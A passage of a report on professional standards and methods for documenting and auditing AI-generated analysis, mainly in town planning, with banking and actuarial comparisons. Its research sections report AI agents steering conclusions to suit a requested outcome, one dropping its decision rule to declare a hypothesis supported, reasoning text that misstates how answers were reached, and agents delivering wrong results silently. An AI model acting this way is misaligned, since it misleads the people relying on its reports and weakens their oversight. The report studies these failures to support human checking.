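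The OCC's framework is more specific about human oversight than the other US guidance. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may consider whether the people overseeing a high-consequence system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Under the framework, validating a system once may not be enough if its answers vary between runs or its supplier changes the model. Banks may also need to keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

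The considerations in the OCC's framework are for examiners and create no new duties for banks. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), departing from it is not enough to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must correct a weakness. Existing law still applies, so a bank whose AI system misleads customers can break consumer protection rules even if it follows the framework.

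The framework may have more influence than its legal status implies. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* recommends that banks pay close attention to it when they design their compliance programmes. A bank that knows what its examiner will look at has a reason to prepare for it.

The OCC also used AI to help prepare the framework. A footnote discloses this and adds that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it doesn't name that person or identify which parts the AI drafted. A surveyor who gave a client the same disclosure would not meet the RICS standard, which requires advance notice and a named professional who accepts responsibility.

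### Actuaries

Actuaries in the United States have had a general standard on modelling, the Actuarial Standards Board's ASOP No. 56, *Modeling*, since October 2020. The profession's code of conduct requires actuaries to observe the standard, though they may depart from it if they disclose and justify doing so. The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and can recommend that an actuary's professional body impose a penalty.

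ASOP No. 56 defines a model broadly, as a simplified representation of real-world relationships that turns inputs into results. That definition covers a neural network that forecasts pension costs more clearly than it covers a chatbot's summary of a pension scheme's rules. The actuary's general duties of skill and care apply to the summary even if the definition does not.

The rule on models built by others is probably the most useful one for supervising AI. An actuary who relies on someone else's model should make a reasonable attempt to understand its original purpose, its general operation, what its results are most sensitive to, and its main strengths and weaknesses, and must disclose the extent of that reliance. This is demanding but possible for a specialised forecasting tool. A general-purpose language model is meant to handle almost any request, so the actuary learns little from its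 original purpose. The actuary should also consider review by another professional, though the standard does not make this a fixed requirement.

The Financial Reporting Council sets technical standards for actuarial work in the United Kingdom. The main one, TAS 100, covers data, assumptions, models and communication with users. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries requires its members to consider whether someone else should review a piece of work and whether that reviewer should be independent. This requirement is weaker than the one for British government analysts, who must get a second check. The International Actuarial Association has produced a paper on documenting AI models. The association is a federation of national bodies and does not discipline individual actuaries, so the paper is binding only if a national body adopts it.

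### Town planners

Town planners' enforceable duties are the least specific to AI, because they come from general codes of conduct that apply whatever tool a planner uses. In the United States, certified planners follow the code of the American Institute of Certified Planners, which is part of the American Planning Association (APA). They breach it if they deliberately, or with reckless indifference, fail to provide adequate, clear and accurate information on planning issues. In Britain, members of the Royal Town Planning Institute (RTPI) must act with due care and diligence and exercise independent professional judgement. Both bodies can discipline members, and expulsion is the most serious penalty.

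How these general words apply to AI-generated analysis is not obvious. A planner who sends a committee an AI-written memo without reading it has arguably been recklessly indifferent to its accuracy. A planner who reads the memo carefully but misses an invented reference probably has not, even though the committee still receives false information. The codes do not specify how much checking is required in cases between these two.

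APA has ethics guidance on AI, and the Planning Institute of Australia issued a statement on AI in November 2025. However, a planner facing a complaint would answer it under the relevant code of conduct.

The clearest rule in England on material from outside comes from the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals and examines local plans. Since September 2024 it has asked people who use AI to create or alter their evidence to declare this and explain how they used it. This helps with the problem raised in Section 1, where officers have to judge an analysis without knowing how it was produced. But it covers only evidence sent to the Inspectorate, and most planning applications go to councils.

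### When Article 14 would apply

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

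Most planning analysis would fall outside these duties, because "high-risk" refers to a list of uses. The Act's list covers AI systems that act as safety components in managing road traffic, assign nurses' shifts according to their individual behaviour, or set a person's life or health insurance premium. It doesn't cover forecasting traffic in 2035, estimating how many nurses a region will need, or projecting a pension scheme's total costs. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't profile people.

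The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts and machinery (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). As of December 2026, planners in the EU have no enforceable duty under Article 14.

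### The standards compared

| Standard | Binding force | Assumptions record | Independent check | Disclosure | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA Book | Guidance for UK government, with mandatory elements | Recommended | Required in all cases | Limitations, to the commissioner | Included, with little detail |
| RICS standard | Binding on members and regulated firms | Required in the reliability decision | Not required | Advance written notice to clients | Included if material |
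| SR 26-2 | None | Sound practice | Effective challenge, as sound practice | Limitations, to the model's users | Excluded |
| OCC framework | None; written for examiners | Documentation is a consideration | Independent challenge is a consideration | Reporting is a consideration | Main subject |
| ASOP No. 56 | Binding on US actuaries, who may justify departures | Documentation to consider | To consider | Limitations and reliance on others' models | Not mentioned by name |
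| AICP and RTPI codes | Binding on members | None specified | None specified | General duties of accuracy and care | General duties apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, from December 2027 at the earliest | None in this article | Human oversight, not a separate assurer | None in this article | Depends on the use |

No standard in the table is strong in every column. A planning office that wants both an independent checker and advance notice to clients would have to combine the AQuA Book with the RICS standard, and no one currently requires it to do so.

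### Binding rules or principles

RICS argues for binding rules mainly on grounds of trust. Pullinger and Rowlands argue that irresponsible use of AI could damage the profession's reputation, and that clients need disclosure to understand where and why a surveyor uses it. A client cannot tell from a finished report whether a surveyor or a language model read the leases. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that discloses its use of AI may also lose clients to a competitor that doesn't, a disadvantage that a rule binding every firm removes.

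*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, makes a different complaint about voluntary guidance. It objects that SR 26-2 leaves bankers to work out the risks of AI agents for themselves. The article cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. This is weak evidence for firmer rules, because generative AI was so little used in 2021 that almost any later number would look like a huge increase. The better point is that standard insurance policies leave gaps in cover, so a firm may learn what it should have done only after a claim.

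The US banking agencies argue for principles rather than detailed rules because a practice that works for one bank may be wrong for another with different models and risks. The OCC adds that the technology is changing quickly, and calls its framework a "living document" that it expects to update. A detailed 2023 rule on testing chatbots, for example, might have been useless or even harmful for supervising an agent in 2026. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes the OCC's approach as technology-neutral, since examiners look at the risks of a particular use and do not restrict a bank merely for adopting something new.

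This argument is convincing for technical tests but much less so for duties of conduct. Telling a client about the use of AI, naming a responsible person and finding a separate checker will remain sensible whichever model or version an analyst uses. The RICS standard largely follows this division, with binding rules on conduct and little technical detail.

The Deloitte case in Australia suggests that a conduct rule can give clients earlier notice of AI use. Deloitte disclosed its use of generative AI only in the corrected version of its report. Under a rule like RICS's, the department would have known before the work began and could have asked for the references to be checked. But notice alone would not have removed the invented sources. A firm can also satisfy many record-keeping rules with a form that nobody reads. The requirement to record testing, for example, does not require a firm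 to do any.

### Duties that no standard specifies

None of these standards gives planners a general duty to keep an agent's full log. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and US examiners may look for records of significant actions, but neither applies to ordinary planning analysis. The AQuA Book requires traceable documentation of the checks, but not a record of every search, file and command. If the office deletes the log, a later reviewer cannot find a caveat that the agent left out of its report, like the one about software testers in Section 1.

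No standard specifically requires anyone to open every cited source and confirm that it supports the claim, though general duties of accuracy arguably imply this check.

The AQuA Book's rule on separation also has a gap, because it doesn't cover a human assurer who passes the work to another AI system and signs the result. Two agents that run on the same underlying model may miss the same errors. An office could put two names on the form and satisfy the wording of the rule while losing most of the independence it is meant to provide.

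Standards also don't specify what should happen when a supplier updates a model during a project. RICS requires a review date and the AQuA Book recommends continuous review, but neither automatically requires repeat checks after an update. A forecast that passed its checks in March might rest on a different model by June, even though the product name and register entry haven't changed.

The standards' largest omission is assumptions that nobody knowingly made. The AQuA Book recommends recording who made each assumption and who signed it off, and RICS requires surveyors to record any relevant assumptions in their reliability decisions. Both provisions work well when an analyst chooses a growth rate and writes it down. But an agent may treat a park that touches a boundary as inside it, or a blank cell as zero, without reporting it. No standard requires the analyst to search the agent's work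 for such choices, and they can't be logged until someone finds them.

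## How should assumptions be documented?

A short request can leave an AI agent with many assumptions to make. Suppose a council asks an agent how many more school places a town will need in twenty years. The request doesn't specify how fast the town will grow, whether a student flat counts as a household, or what to do with blank rows in the data. The agent has to settle each of these to produce a number. Its choices may all be reasonable, but other reasonable choices could give a different number, so the council needs to know which choices the agent made.

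### Same data, different answers

People make these silent choices too. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams of researchers used the same soccer records to test whether referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Their odds ratios ranged from 0.89, slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither expertise, prior beliefs, nor other analysts' ratings of the work readily explained the spread, so a client could not have avoided the problem by hiring a better-rated team.

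AI systems can also give different results for the same request. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models twelve years of public appointment records from the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with instructions like those a manager might give a junior analyst. They made 480 attempts, ten for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. The final calculation tested whether the share of reappointments changed with the number of appointments a department made. Some attempts found that the share rose and others that it fell. Most found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few did find one. Results differed even at temperature zero, the least random setting.

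The differences began largely in data preparation. For example, when records had the same date, the sorting method determined which appointment counted as a person's first. Few managers would think to ask about that. The models in this test wrote their code in a single attempt and could not check the results and correct them.

AI agents can answer the same question differently because they define its terms differently. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents six questions about ten years of trading in a US investment fund. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers. Both answers can be correct, because fewer shares can be worth more dollars if the share price rises. Answers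 to a question about traffic growth could differ in the same way, depending on whether agents measured the number of trips or the number of miles driven.

Other choices matter much less. When the agents estimated the trend in the gap between quoted buying and selling prices, the middle half of their answers spanned only 0.43 percentage points a year. An assumptions log therefore has to include both each choice and how much it affects the result.

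### How the request steers the result

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, told their AI analysts exactly which quantity to estimate, and the answers still varied. Across 4,946 runs on three datasets, including the soccer records, they also gave the analysts different personas, or short instructions about outlook. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when the persona encouraged the analyst to search hard for supporting results than when it was sceptical. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect. Excluding the third of runs that an AI auditor rejected narrowed the gap but did not close it. A head of transport who asks an agent to "show why we need the bypass" gives it a similar persona, so the wording of the request is part of the evidence for judging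 the result.

In another experiment, a stated belief was enough to change the results. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each of 160 agents one of two opposing beliefs about a question, then had it fit 100 statistical models and choose one to report. Agents given a pro-immigration belief tended to find that immigration raises public support for the welfare state, while those given an anti-immigration belief tended to find that immigration lowers it. Another AI model found no major error in 86% of the 160 reports, and most human reviewers accepted 31 of a sample of 40. The two groups' results were almost identical in the first of ten rounds of modelling. They moved apart as the agents explored, and further apart when each agent picked its final result, but someone who reads only the final report cannot see either step.

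In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) obtained more reassuring results on the same immigration question. They ran each of two agents twenty times, and most estimates were close to those of human teams. An anti-immigration belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. The two experiments used different models, and Miao and colleagues made every agent pick one result from 100, which may have allowed the beliefs to influence the results more. Neither study tested that explanation.

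When explicitly asked for supportive findings, Claude Code, one of the two agents, declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although its estimates barely moved. It did this mainly by leaving out the rule for deciding what would count as support. A log of the estimates alone would not have shown the change, so the log should also include the decision rule, with a date showing that someone set it before seeing the results.

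### When every run agrees

Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two suppliers. This can expose assumptions that differ between runs, but not those that all runs share. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all fitted the same basic kind of trend line. None used a method based on relative changes, although 58% of teams had done so in the human study on which the experiment was based. The wording of the instructions may have discouraged it. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 measured volume in shares. An analyst who used only those agents would have seen near-perfect agreement and little sign that the definition of volume mattered.

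Having agents review one another did not settle which choice was best. Written AI reviews left the spread of answers almost unchanged. Agents that saw the five top-rated reports changed their methods, but Gao and Xiao attribute this mostly to imitation. When measuring trading volume, 87% of agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

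### What to record

The Government Analysis Function describes three logs in the AQuA Book.

| Log | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Each assumption, its effect and reliability, when and why someone made it, who made it and who signed it off |
| Decisions | Each decision, when and why someone made it, who made it and who signed it off |
| Data | Data that the commissioner supplied or the analysis produced, with a risk assessment and sign-off |

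In the school forecast, the growth rate is an assumption because it is a claim about the future. Counting a student flat as a household is a decision about method, and the file of household counts belongs in the data log. The book doesn't give a separate list of fields for the data log, but it suggests that, at handover, all three logs could cover source, ownership, reliability and any sensitivity analysis, which tests how much a result changes when an input changes. If the analyst uses a substitute for missing data, such as a neighbouring town's figures, the record should explain the choice and its effect.

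An AI-generated analysis needs several more records.

| Additional record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Model, version and settings | A supplier can change the model behind an unchanged product name |
| Prompts and supplied files | The wording and the material can steer the result |
| Code | It contains choices that the written report may omit |
| Tool calls | They show which searches, files and commands the agent used |
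| Data dates | The period covered, the publication date and the download date can all differ |
| Rejected alternatives | They show whether someone selected a convenient answer |
| Origin of each assumption | It separates a person's choices from the system's |

Of these, the code is the hardest to do without. Alizadeh and colleagues asked their agents to reproduce 72 published figures. Both agents reproduced the results exactly when they had the original code. Without it, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% of them, though both agents usually got the direction and statistical significance right. Part of the problem was that the published paper didn't mention four choices about data preparation. One was how to handle the value 999,996, which the survey used to mark people who had not given their household income. An analyst who doesn't know this will treat the number as their actual income.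 The agents' different readings of the four choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

The International Actuarial Association's *Documentation of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) suggests summarising the data in a structured "data card" and the model in a structured "model card". The data card would include the period the data cover or the date they were extracted. The model card would explain why the team chose its method, what they compared it with, and whether they used a platform such as ChatGPT to help build the model. The association also recommends a change history that names who made and authorised each change. The document does not list prompts or tool calls as fields, so a planner using an agent would have to add them. Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose the exact prompts just as they disclose code and data.

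The record of rejected alternatives should include whole runs that the analyst discarded. One of Miao and colleagues' analyses took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so an analyst could run twenty forecasts for about $34 and submit the most convenient. Miao and colleagues propose exposing such selection with the m-value, which is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If only four of 200 such analyses forecast a shortage of school places at least as large as the one reported, the m-value is about 0.02. Nobody can calculate the m-value from a file that contains only the chosen run. A low value doesn't prove that the forecast is wrong, but the analyst should be able to explain why the result is so unusual.

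### From the brief to the expiry date

Assumptions are easiest to document before the agent starts. The brief should state the decision at stake, the quantity to forecast, the definitions, the data, any exclusions and the rule for drawing a conclusion. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the method that one human team had documented for the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The estimates clustered around the team's original result. The test covered only one method on one dataset, but it suggests that a detailed brief can remove much of the variation in estimates.

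No brief covers everything, so before the system calculates any results, the analyst should next have it list the choices it still has to make. The list should give the main options for each choice and the file or variable concerned. Gao and Xiao built a system that does this for published research. One agent lists the possible choices, and a second removes those it judges indefensible. Across ten papers, the first agent listed 138 to 266 options per paper, spread over 10 to 28 decisions.

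A single list of assumptions may be incomplete. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), a similar project that analysed each paper once, acknowledges that different agents might have produced different lists. A form with fixed headings can also miss choices. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 items that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their runs did not fit the categories they had set in advance. The form needs space for entries that fit no heading, and a second list from another supplier's model may include choices the first one missed.

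The analyst then compares the list with the code, looking for filters, joins, fixed numbers and default settings. If the code contains a choice that is not on the list, the analyst adds it and marks it as undeclared. If a listed item is missing from the code, the agent may have described a step it never took. Several mismatches of either kind are a reason to distrust the rest of the list.

To rank the entries by effect, the analyst changes each one to a reasonable alternative and reruns the calculation. In one of the ten papers that Gao and Xiao assessed, the conclusion held in 58% of the defensible versions of the analysis that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative definition. The papers largely omitted the choices with the most power to overturn their conclusions. This ranking would have put those choices at the top of the log.

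A named person should sign off on each assumption that could change the decision, and can approve the minor ones as a group. The right person to do this depends on the assumption. A demographer can judge a growth rate, but the commissioner should decide whether the plan has to provide for students. If the system introduced the assumption, the log should also name the analyst who adopted it, because the system cannot be held responsible for it.

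Finally, each important entry needs an expiry date. The AQuA Book calls this a "sunset date", meaning the date after which data should be refreshed or reviewed, or after which an analysis or model should not be used. An event can be a better trigger than a date. For example, a household forecast might expire when the next census results come out.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a town has 40,000 households and 1,500 spare places in its primary schools. The council asks an agent how many more places it will need in 20 years, but doesn't specify a growth rate. The agent's script multiplies the number of households by 1.012 each year, which is growth of 1.2%. After 20 years the town has about 50,780 households, or 10,780 more than today. At 0.8% a year it would have about 46,910, or 6,910 more. Lowering the growth rate by 0.4 percentage points therefore cuts the number of added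 households by more than a third.

The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The number of households grows by 1.2% a year for 20 years |
| Origin | AI agent; undeclared, found in the script by the analyst |
| Model and run | Version 4.2, run 3 of 5 |
| Reason for accepting it | It matches average local growth over the past ten years |
| Source and dates | Council household estimates for 2015 to 2025, downloaded 9 November 2026 |
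| Rejected alternative | 0.8%, the average over the past 20 years |
| Effect | At 0.8%, added households fall from 10,780 to 6,910 |
| Reliability | Low, because the ten years include one unusually large estate |
| Adopted by | A. Morgan, lead analyst, 12 November 2026 |
| Signed off by | R. Hughes, head of school planning, 16 November 2026 |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or the next official household projections if sooner |

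The agent made two more assumptions: that each added household would bring 0.3 primary pupils, and that existing households would continue to send 8,000. On these figures the town gains 3,234 pupils. After they fill the 1,500 spare places, it is 1,734 places short. A one-at-a-time sensitivity table changes a single assumption in each row and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Extra pupils | Places short |
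|---|---|---|
| None | 3,234 | 1,734 |
| Growth of 0.8% a year | 2,073 | 573 |
| 0.2 pupils per added household | 2,156 | 656 |
| 5% fewer pupils from existing households | 2,834 | 1,334 |

The table correctly ranks the growth rate as the most influential of the three assumptions, at least for the alternatives tested. But every row shows a shortage, so the council might conclude that it needs a new school whatever happens. If growth is 0.8% and each added household brings 0.2 pupils, the town gains only 1,382 pupils and has 118 places to spare. The table omits this case because no row changes two assumptions at once.

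Adding the separate effects doesn't give the right answer either. The lower growth rate reduces the shortage by 1,161 places and the lower pupil rate reduces it by 1,078, so adding them would give 505 spare places. The correct figure is 118 because the lower pupil rate applies to fewer new households. If both rates turned out higher than expected, adding the effects would understate the shortage.

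The assumptions may also be linked. If young families can't afford to live in the town, it may grow more slowly and have fewer pupils per household. Both changes together, which the table leaves out, could then be more likely than either one alone.

The remedy is to test combinations of only the most important assumptions. Three assumptions with two values each require eight runs, while ten would require 1,024. Gao and Xiao's system combines the options for the four to eight most consequential decisions and holds the rest at a default. For the school forecast, the council could see from eight runs that its need for a new school depends on two uncertain rates.

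### Can the model's explanation be the record?

Many AI systems can show their reasoning as they work or explain it afterwards, but this text may not describe how they reached their answers. An office that files it as the log to save time therefore risks keeping an inaccurate record. Researchers call an explanation faithful if the steps it describes are the ones that led to the answer. They cannot easily observe those steps inside a model, so they look for contradictions in its behaviour. For example, if a model answers yes when asked whether ward A will grow faster than ward B, and yes again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time, it probably produced the arguments to fit the answers.

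Another method is to put a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions using it. Chen and colleagues studied this problem in 2025 and concluded, as their title states, that *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Unfaithful explanations also occur on standard test questions without planted hints, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

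*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that found a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit key factors. An explanation could therefore be accurate but leave out the assumption that a planner needs. The paper also describes findings that a model's working text may be more faithful than the answer it shows to the user, which is a reason to save the working text in the log if the supplier makes it available.

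Most of this research uses short test questions. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) is closer to professional work, because it used one AI system to diagnose another's mistakes in financial research. In one case, the diagnosis was that correcting a single decision would fix all the later growth figures. But in a repeat run, the agent made that decision correctly and still failed all eight checks, so someone who saw only the first run would have had a convincing but wrong explanation. Three repeat runs used three different bases for the same figure, and none came close enough to the expected answer to pass.

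Reasoning text can still help a reviewer find decisions. In Miao and colleagues' logs, two agents found similar negative estimates of immigration's effect on support for welfare. One treated the estimate as evidence for its belief, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and planned a new method. A reviewer who read that passage would know which part of the code to examine.

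The "reason" field in the log should therefore contain the analyst's justification for accepting the assumption, not the model's account of how it chose the assumption. Whether ten years of local data justify a 1.2% growth rate does not depend on why the agent chose that rate. The log's record of what the agent did should come from the code, files and tool calls.

### What full logging costs

Software can save prompts, code and tool calls automatically, so the main drawback of a full log is the time it takes to read. Gao and Xiao's system took a median of 3.2 hours of agent time and $56 to assess a paper. An analyst who spent five minutes on each of the 138 to 266 options it listed would need roughly 12 to 22 hours. A council might accept that for a school-building programme but not for a memo due the next day.

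A long log can also make an important entry hard to find, such as a growth rate among 200 notes on rounding and file names. The International Actuarial Association advises matching the level of detail to the significance, risk and complexity of the model. An office could save everything automatically but write full entries only for assumptions that might change the decision and for any the agent failed to declare. Saved prompts and files may contain personal or confidential information, so the office has to limit who can open them and decide when to delete them.

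The benefits of a log often come later. *Frequently Asked Questions*, draft guidance for British government analysts, says that good logs help a team explain why an analysis works as it does and resist unrealistic demands. The guidance also covers quick, one-off jobs, because they often feed into important policy decisions. A sensible minimum for such a job is the prompt, the model version, the data, the code and a half-page list of the most important assumptions. An analyst can put this record together on the day, but it may be impossible to reconstruct a year later, especially if the supplier has withdrawn the model.

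## How is an AI-generated analysis audited?

An audit goes beyond the log of what an agent did and tests whether the agent did it correctly and whether the result suits the decision. The assurer should start with the checks that would make the others unnecessary if the analysis failed them. For example, if the council needs an hourly traffic forecast and the agent produced a daily one, the assurer doesn't need to rerun the code.

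### The question, the inputs and the citations

The assurer first asks the commissioner what decision is pending, then compares the answer with the request the agent received and with the quantity in the final report. Asking only the analyst isn't enough, because an analyst who misunderstood the commission will have passed the misunderstanding on to the agent. In British government work, the assurer can also check against a specification of the question, its context and its boundaries, which the commissioner should already have signed.

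Next, she traces each important input to its source. She downloads a fresh copy of the data from the publisher and checks whether its row count, column totals and dates match the file the agent used. This can reveal that the agent's file is out of date, incomplete or altered. The Government Analysis Function also lists tests of the data themselves, such as checking for internal consistency and screening for outliers. For example, if a café is listed as having 4,000 employees, the figure was probably entered with extra zeros.

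The auditor opens every cited source, finds the relevant passage and compares it with the claim, including the place, the date and any conditions. A genuine study of parking in central London may not apply to a market town. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. If the auditor can't obtain a source, they record the claim as unconfirmed.

### Reading and running the code

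The assurer should read the code before the agent's explanation of it, because the two can differ. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives an example in which trial accounts are excluded according to the rationale but included in the database query. The same mismatch could occur in a housing report if the code counts demolished homes that are excluded according to the explanation.

The auditor then reruns the code on a fresh machine or virtual machine that holds only the files the analyst handed over. If the script relies on a file or value left over from an earlier session, it will stop or give a different result.

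The AQuA Book lists six types of verification technique, and three of them apply directly to an agent's code. In static analysis, the assurer reads the code before anyone runs it, looking for errors such as a file name with the wrong year, a filter that removes rows, or a growth rate typed in as a fixed number.

Dynamic analysis tests how the code behaves when it runs. A unit test gives one piece of code an input with a known answer. For example, code that adds up jobs should return 60 for three workplaces with 10, 20 and 30 jobs. An integration test checks that the pieces work together. A stress test uses extreme inputs, such as an empty file or a ward with no homes. If a model predicts 400 car trips from a development with no homes, something other than homes is producing that figure.

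Constraint analysis tests whether the code obeys rules that should always hold. For example, shares of land use must add up to 100%, and matching workplaces to wards must not create new workplaces. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to average a measure of magnetic activity from three files without column headings. The software used the first row of data as headings, and a later join made the table 260 times longer without producing an error message. A rule that flagged any growth above fivefold caught the fault in a 100-row trial.

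Software can apply such rules while an agent works. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks each operation against what the agent has already seen of the data. If a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", for example, the system rejects a filter for "United States". They compared it with DS-STAR, an agent that already reviews its own plans and results. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of 1,054 tasks, and in 405 of those failures it delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a problem. With the new system, these silent errors fell to 289.

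Among the results the agents delivered, the share with a faulty data transformation fell from 12.4% to 3.7%, but the share with the wrong scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Automatic rules can detect a bad join, but they are much less able to detect that the agent has chosen the wrong year or district, so the assurer still has to compare the data with the commissioner's question.

### Totals, plausibility and findings

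Once the code has been tested, the assurer checks the main totals against figures from a source the agent didn't use. If the agent's data and the official total come from the same survey, agreement shows only that the agent copied the survey correctly. Before comparing the figures, she should decide how large a gap she will accept, because almost any gap is easy to justify afterwards.

A domain expert then judges whether the result is plausible. It helps if the expert writes down a likely range before seeing the agent's figure, which might otherwise influence the estimate. For complex work, the Government Analysis Function recommends also involving experts at the design stage, so that the team understands the limits of its method, and ideally testing against independent reference cases.

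Finally, the assurer records each check and its result, including the checks that found nothing. For each error, she should also record its effect on the result, the correction and who made the correction. She then repeats the checks on everything that depends on the corrected step, because a correction can introduce a new error. If she runs out of time, the assurance statement that accompanies the analysis should disclose which checks she did not complete.

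### A worked example

In this invented example, a council asks an agent how many jobs there are in a business district. The agent has a register of 500 workplaces, but the headcount is blank for 60 of them. Its script deletes those 60 rows and adds up the rest. The agent reports 11,000 jobs and an average of 25 per workplace, without mentioning the deleted rows.

The official total is 12,600. The gap is 1,600 jobs, or about 13% of the official figure, and the assurer had decided to investigate anything above 5%. She confirms that both figures cover the same area, the same year and the same definition of a job. Then she divides 11,000 by the reported average of 25 and gets 440 establishments, not 500. She counts the rows at each step of the script and finds that 500 go into the cleaning step and 440 come out. All 60 missing rows have blank headcounts.

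The missing rows make up 12% of the register, so they could account for nearly all of the gap, but the assurer doesn't yet know that they do. If the 60 establishments also average 25 jobs, they add 1,500, and the new total of 12,500 is within 1% of the official one. If they are mostly small cafés with five jobs each, they add only 300, the total is still 10% too low, and she has another error to find. The analyst therefore needs to get the real headcounts from the employers or another register, rather than fill each blank with 25.

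Several sensible checks would have missed the deleted rows:

| Check | Result | Finds the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the script | 11,000 again | No |
| Add up the cleaned table by hand | 11,000, because the 60 rows are already missing | No |
| Double every headcount | 22,000, as expected | No |
| Compare 20 rows of the cleaned table with the register | All 20 match | No |
| Compare 20 random rows of the register with the cleaned table | At least one is probably missing | Very likely |
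| Run three test rows, one of them blank | Two rows come out | Yes |
| Count rows before and after cleaning | 500, then 440 | Yes |

Checking 20 rows takes about the same time whether they come from the original register or the cleaned table, but only a sample from the register can reveal the deletions. It has about a 93% chance of including at least one of the deleted establishments.

Even the row count would miss the error if the script had treated each blank as zero. All 500 rows would remain and the total would still be 11,000, so the assurer would need to count the blanks in the original file. Reconciliation would also have missed both errors if the agent had counted a 1,600-job hospital twice, because its total would then have matched the official figure exactly.

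### Three ways to test an estimate

A forecast for 2046 cannot be checked against an official total. Financial auditors face the same difficulty when a company estimates the cost of a lawsuit that no court has decided. *ISA 540 (Revised)*, an international standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), gives three ways to test an estimate. Auditors must use at least one, and they must not favour evidence that supports the estimate over evidence that contradicts it. All three methods can be applied to the forecast of school places in Section 4.

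One approach is to test how the company made its estimate. The auditor examines the method, the data and the significant assumptions, checks the calculations, and looks for signs of bias in the choices. The assumptions must also be consistent with each other. If the town's growth comes mainly from one-bedroom flats, for example, 0.3 primary pupils per added household looks too high. Where an estimate depends on the company's own plans, the auditor asks whether the company intends to carry them out and is able to. An assurer could ask the same about a developer whose 900 homes are in the forecast.

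The auditor can also build an independent estimate or range. A range may include only reasonable amounts that the evidence supports. In the school example, combining the two growth rates with the two pupil rates gave results from 118 spare places to a shortage of 1,734. If local records support 0.3 pupils per household and nothing supports 0.2, the auditor's range narrows to a shortage of between 573 and 1,734 places. The agent's forecast of a 1,734-place shortage is at the top of that range, so she should ask the analyst why the council should plan for the highest figure.

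The third approach is to examine what happened between the company's estimate and the date of the auditor's report. If the council delays its decision by a year, the assurer can count the households the town has added. Growth of 1.2% would add 480 in the first year, and growth of 0.8% would add 320. A count of 330 would cast doubt on the higher rate, though one year of slow growth isn't enough to determine the rate over twenty years. The auditor also has to consider whether circumstances have changed since the estimate, for example because a strike delayed the opening of an estate. For a long forecast, this is usually the weakest of the three tests, and backtests on past periods (Section 6) can provide more evidence.

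An independent estimate is practical for planners because it doesn't require access to the original model. A planning officer who receives a developer's traffic forecast without the code can still estimate the traffic herself.

### Black box models and withheld code

Much of the audit of a black box model depends on preparation at the design stage. The Government Analysis Function advises analysts to define the situation and the prediction, assess the quality of the data (including the data behind any pre-trained model), and search the literature for suitable methods. They should normally build the model with one part of the data, validate it with another, and test the final version on a part they haven't used. They should also consider automating checks for unexpected behaviour and planning when to retrain the model.

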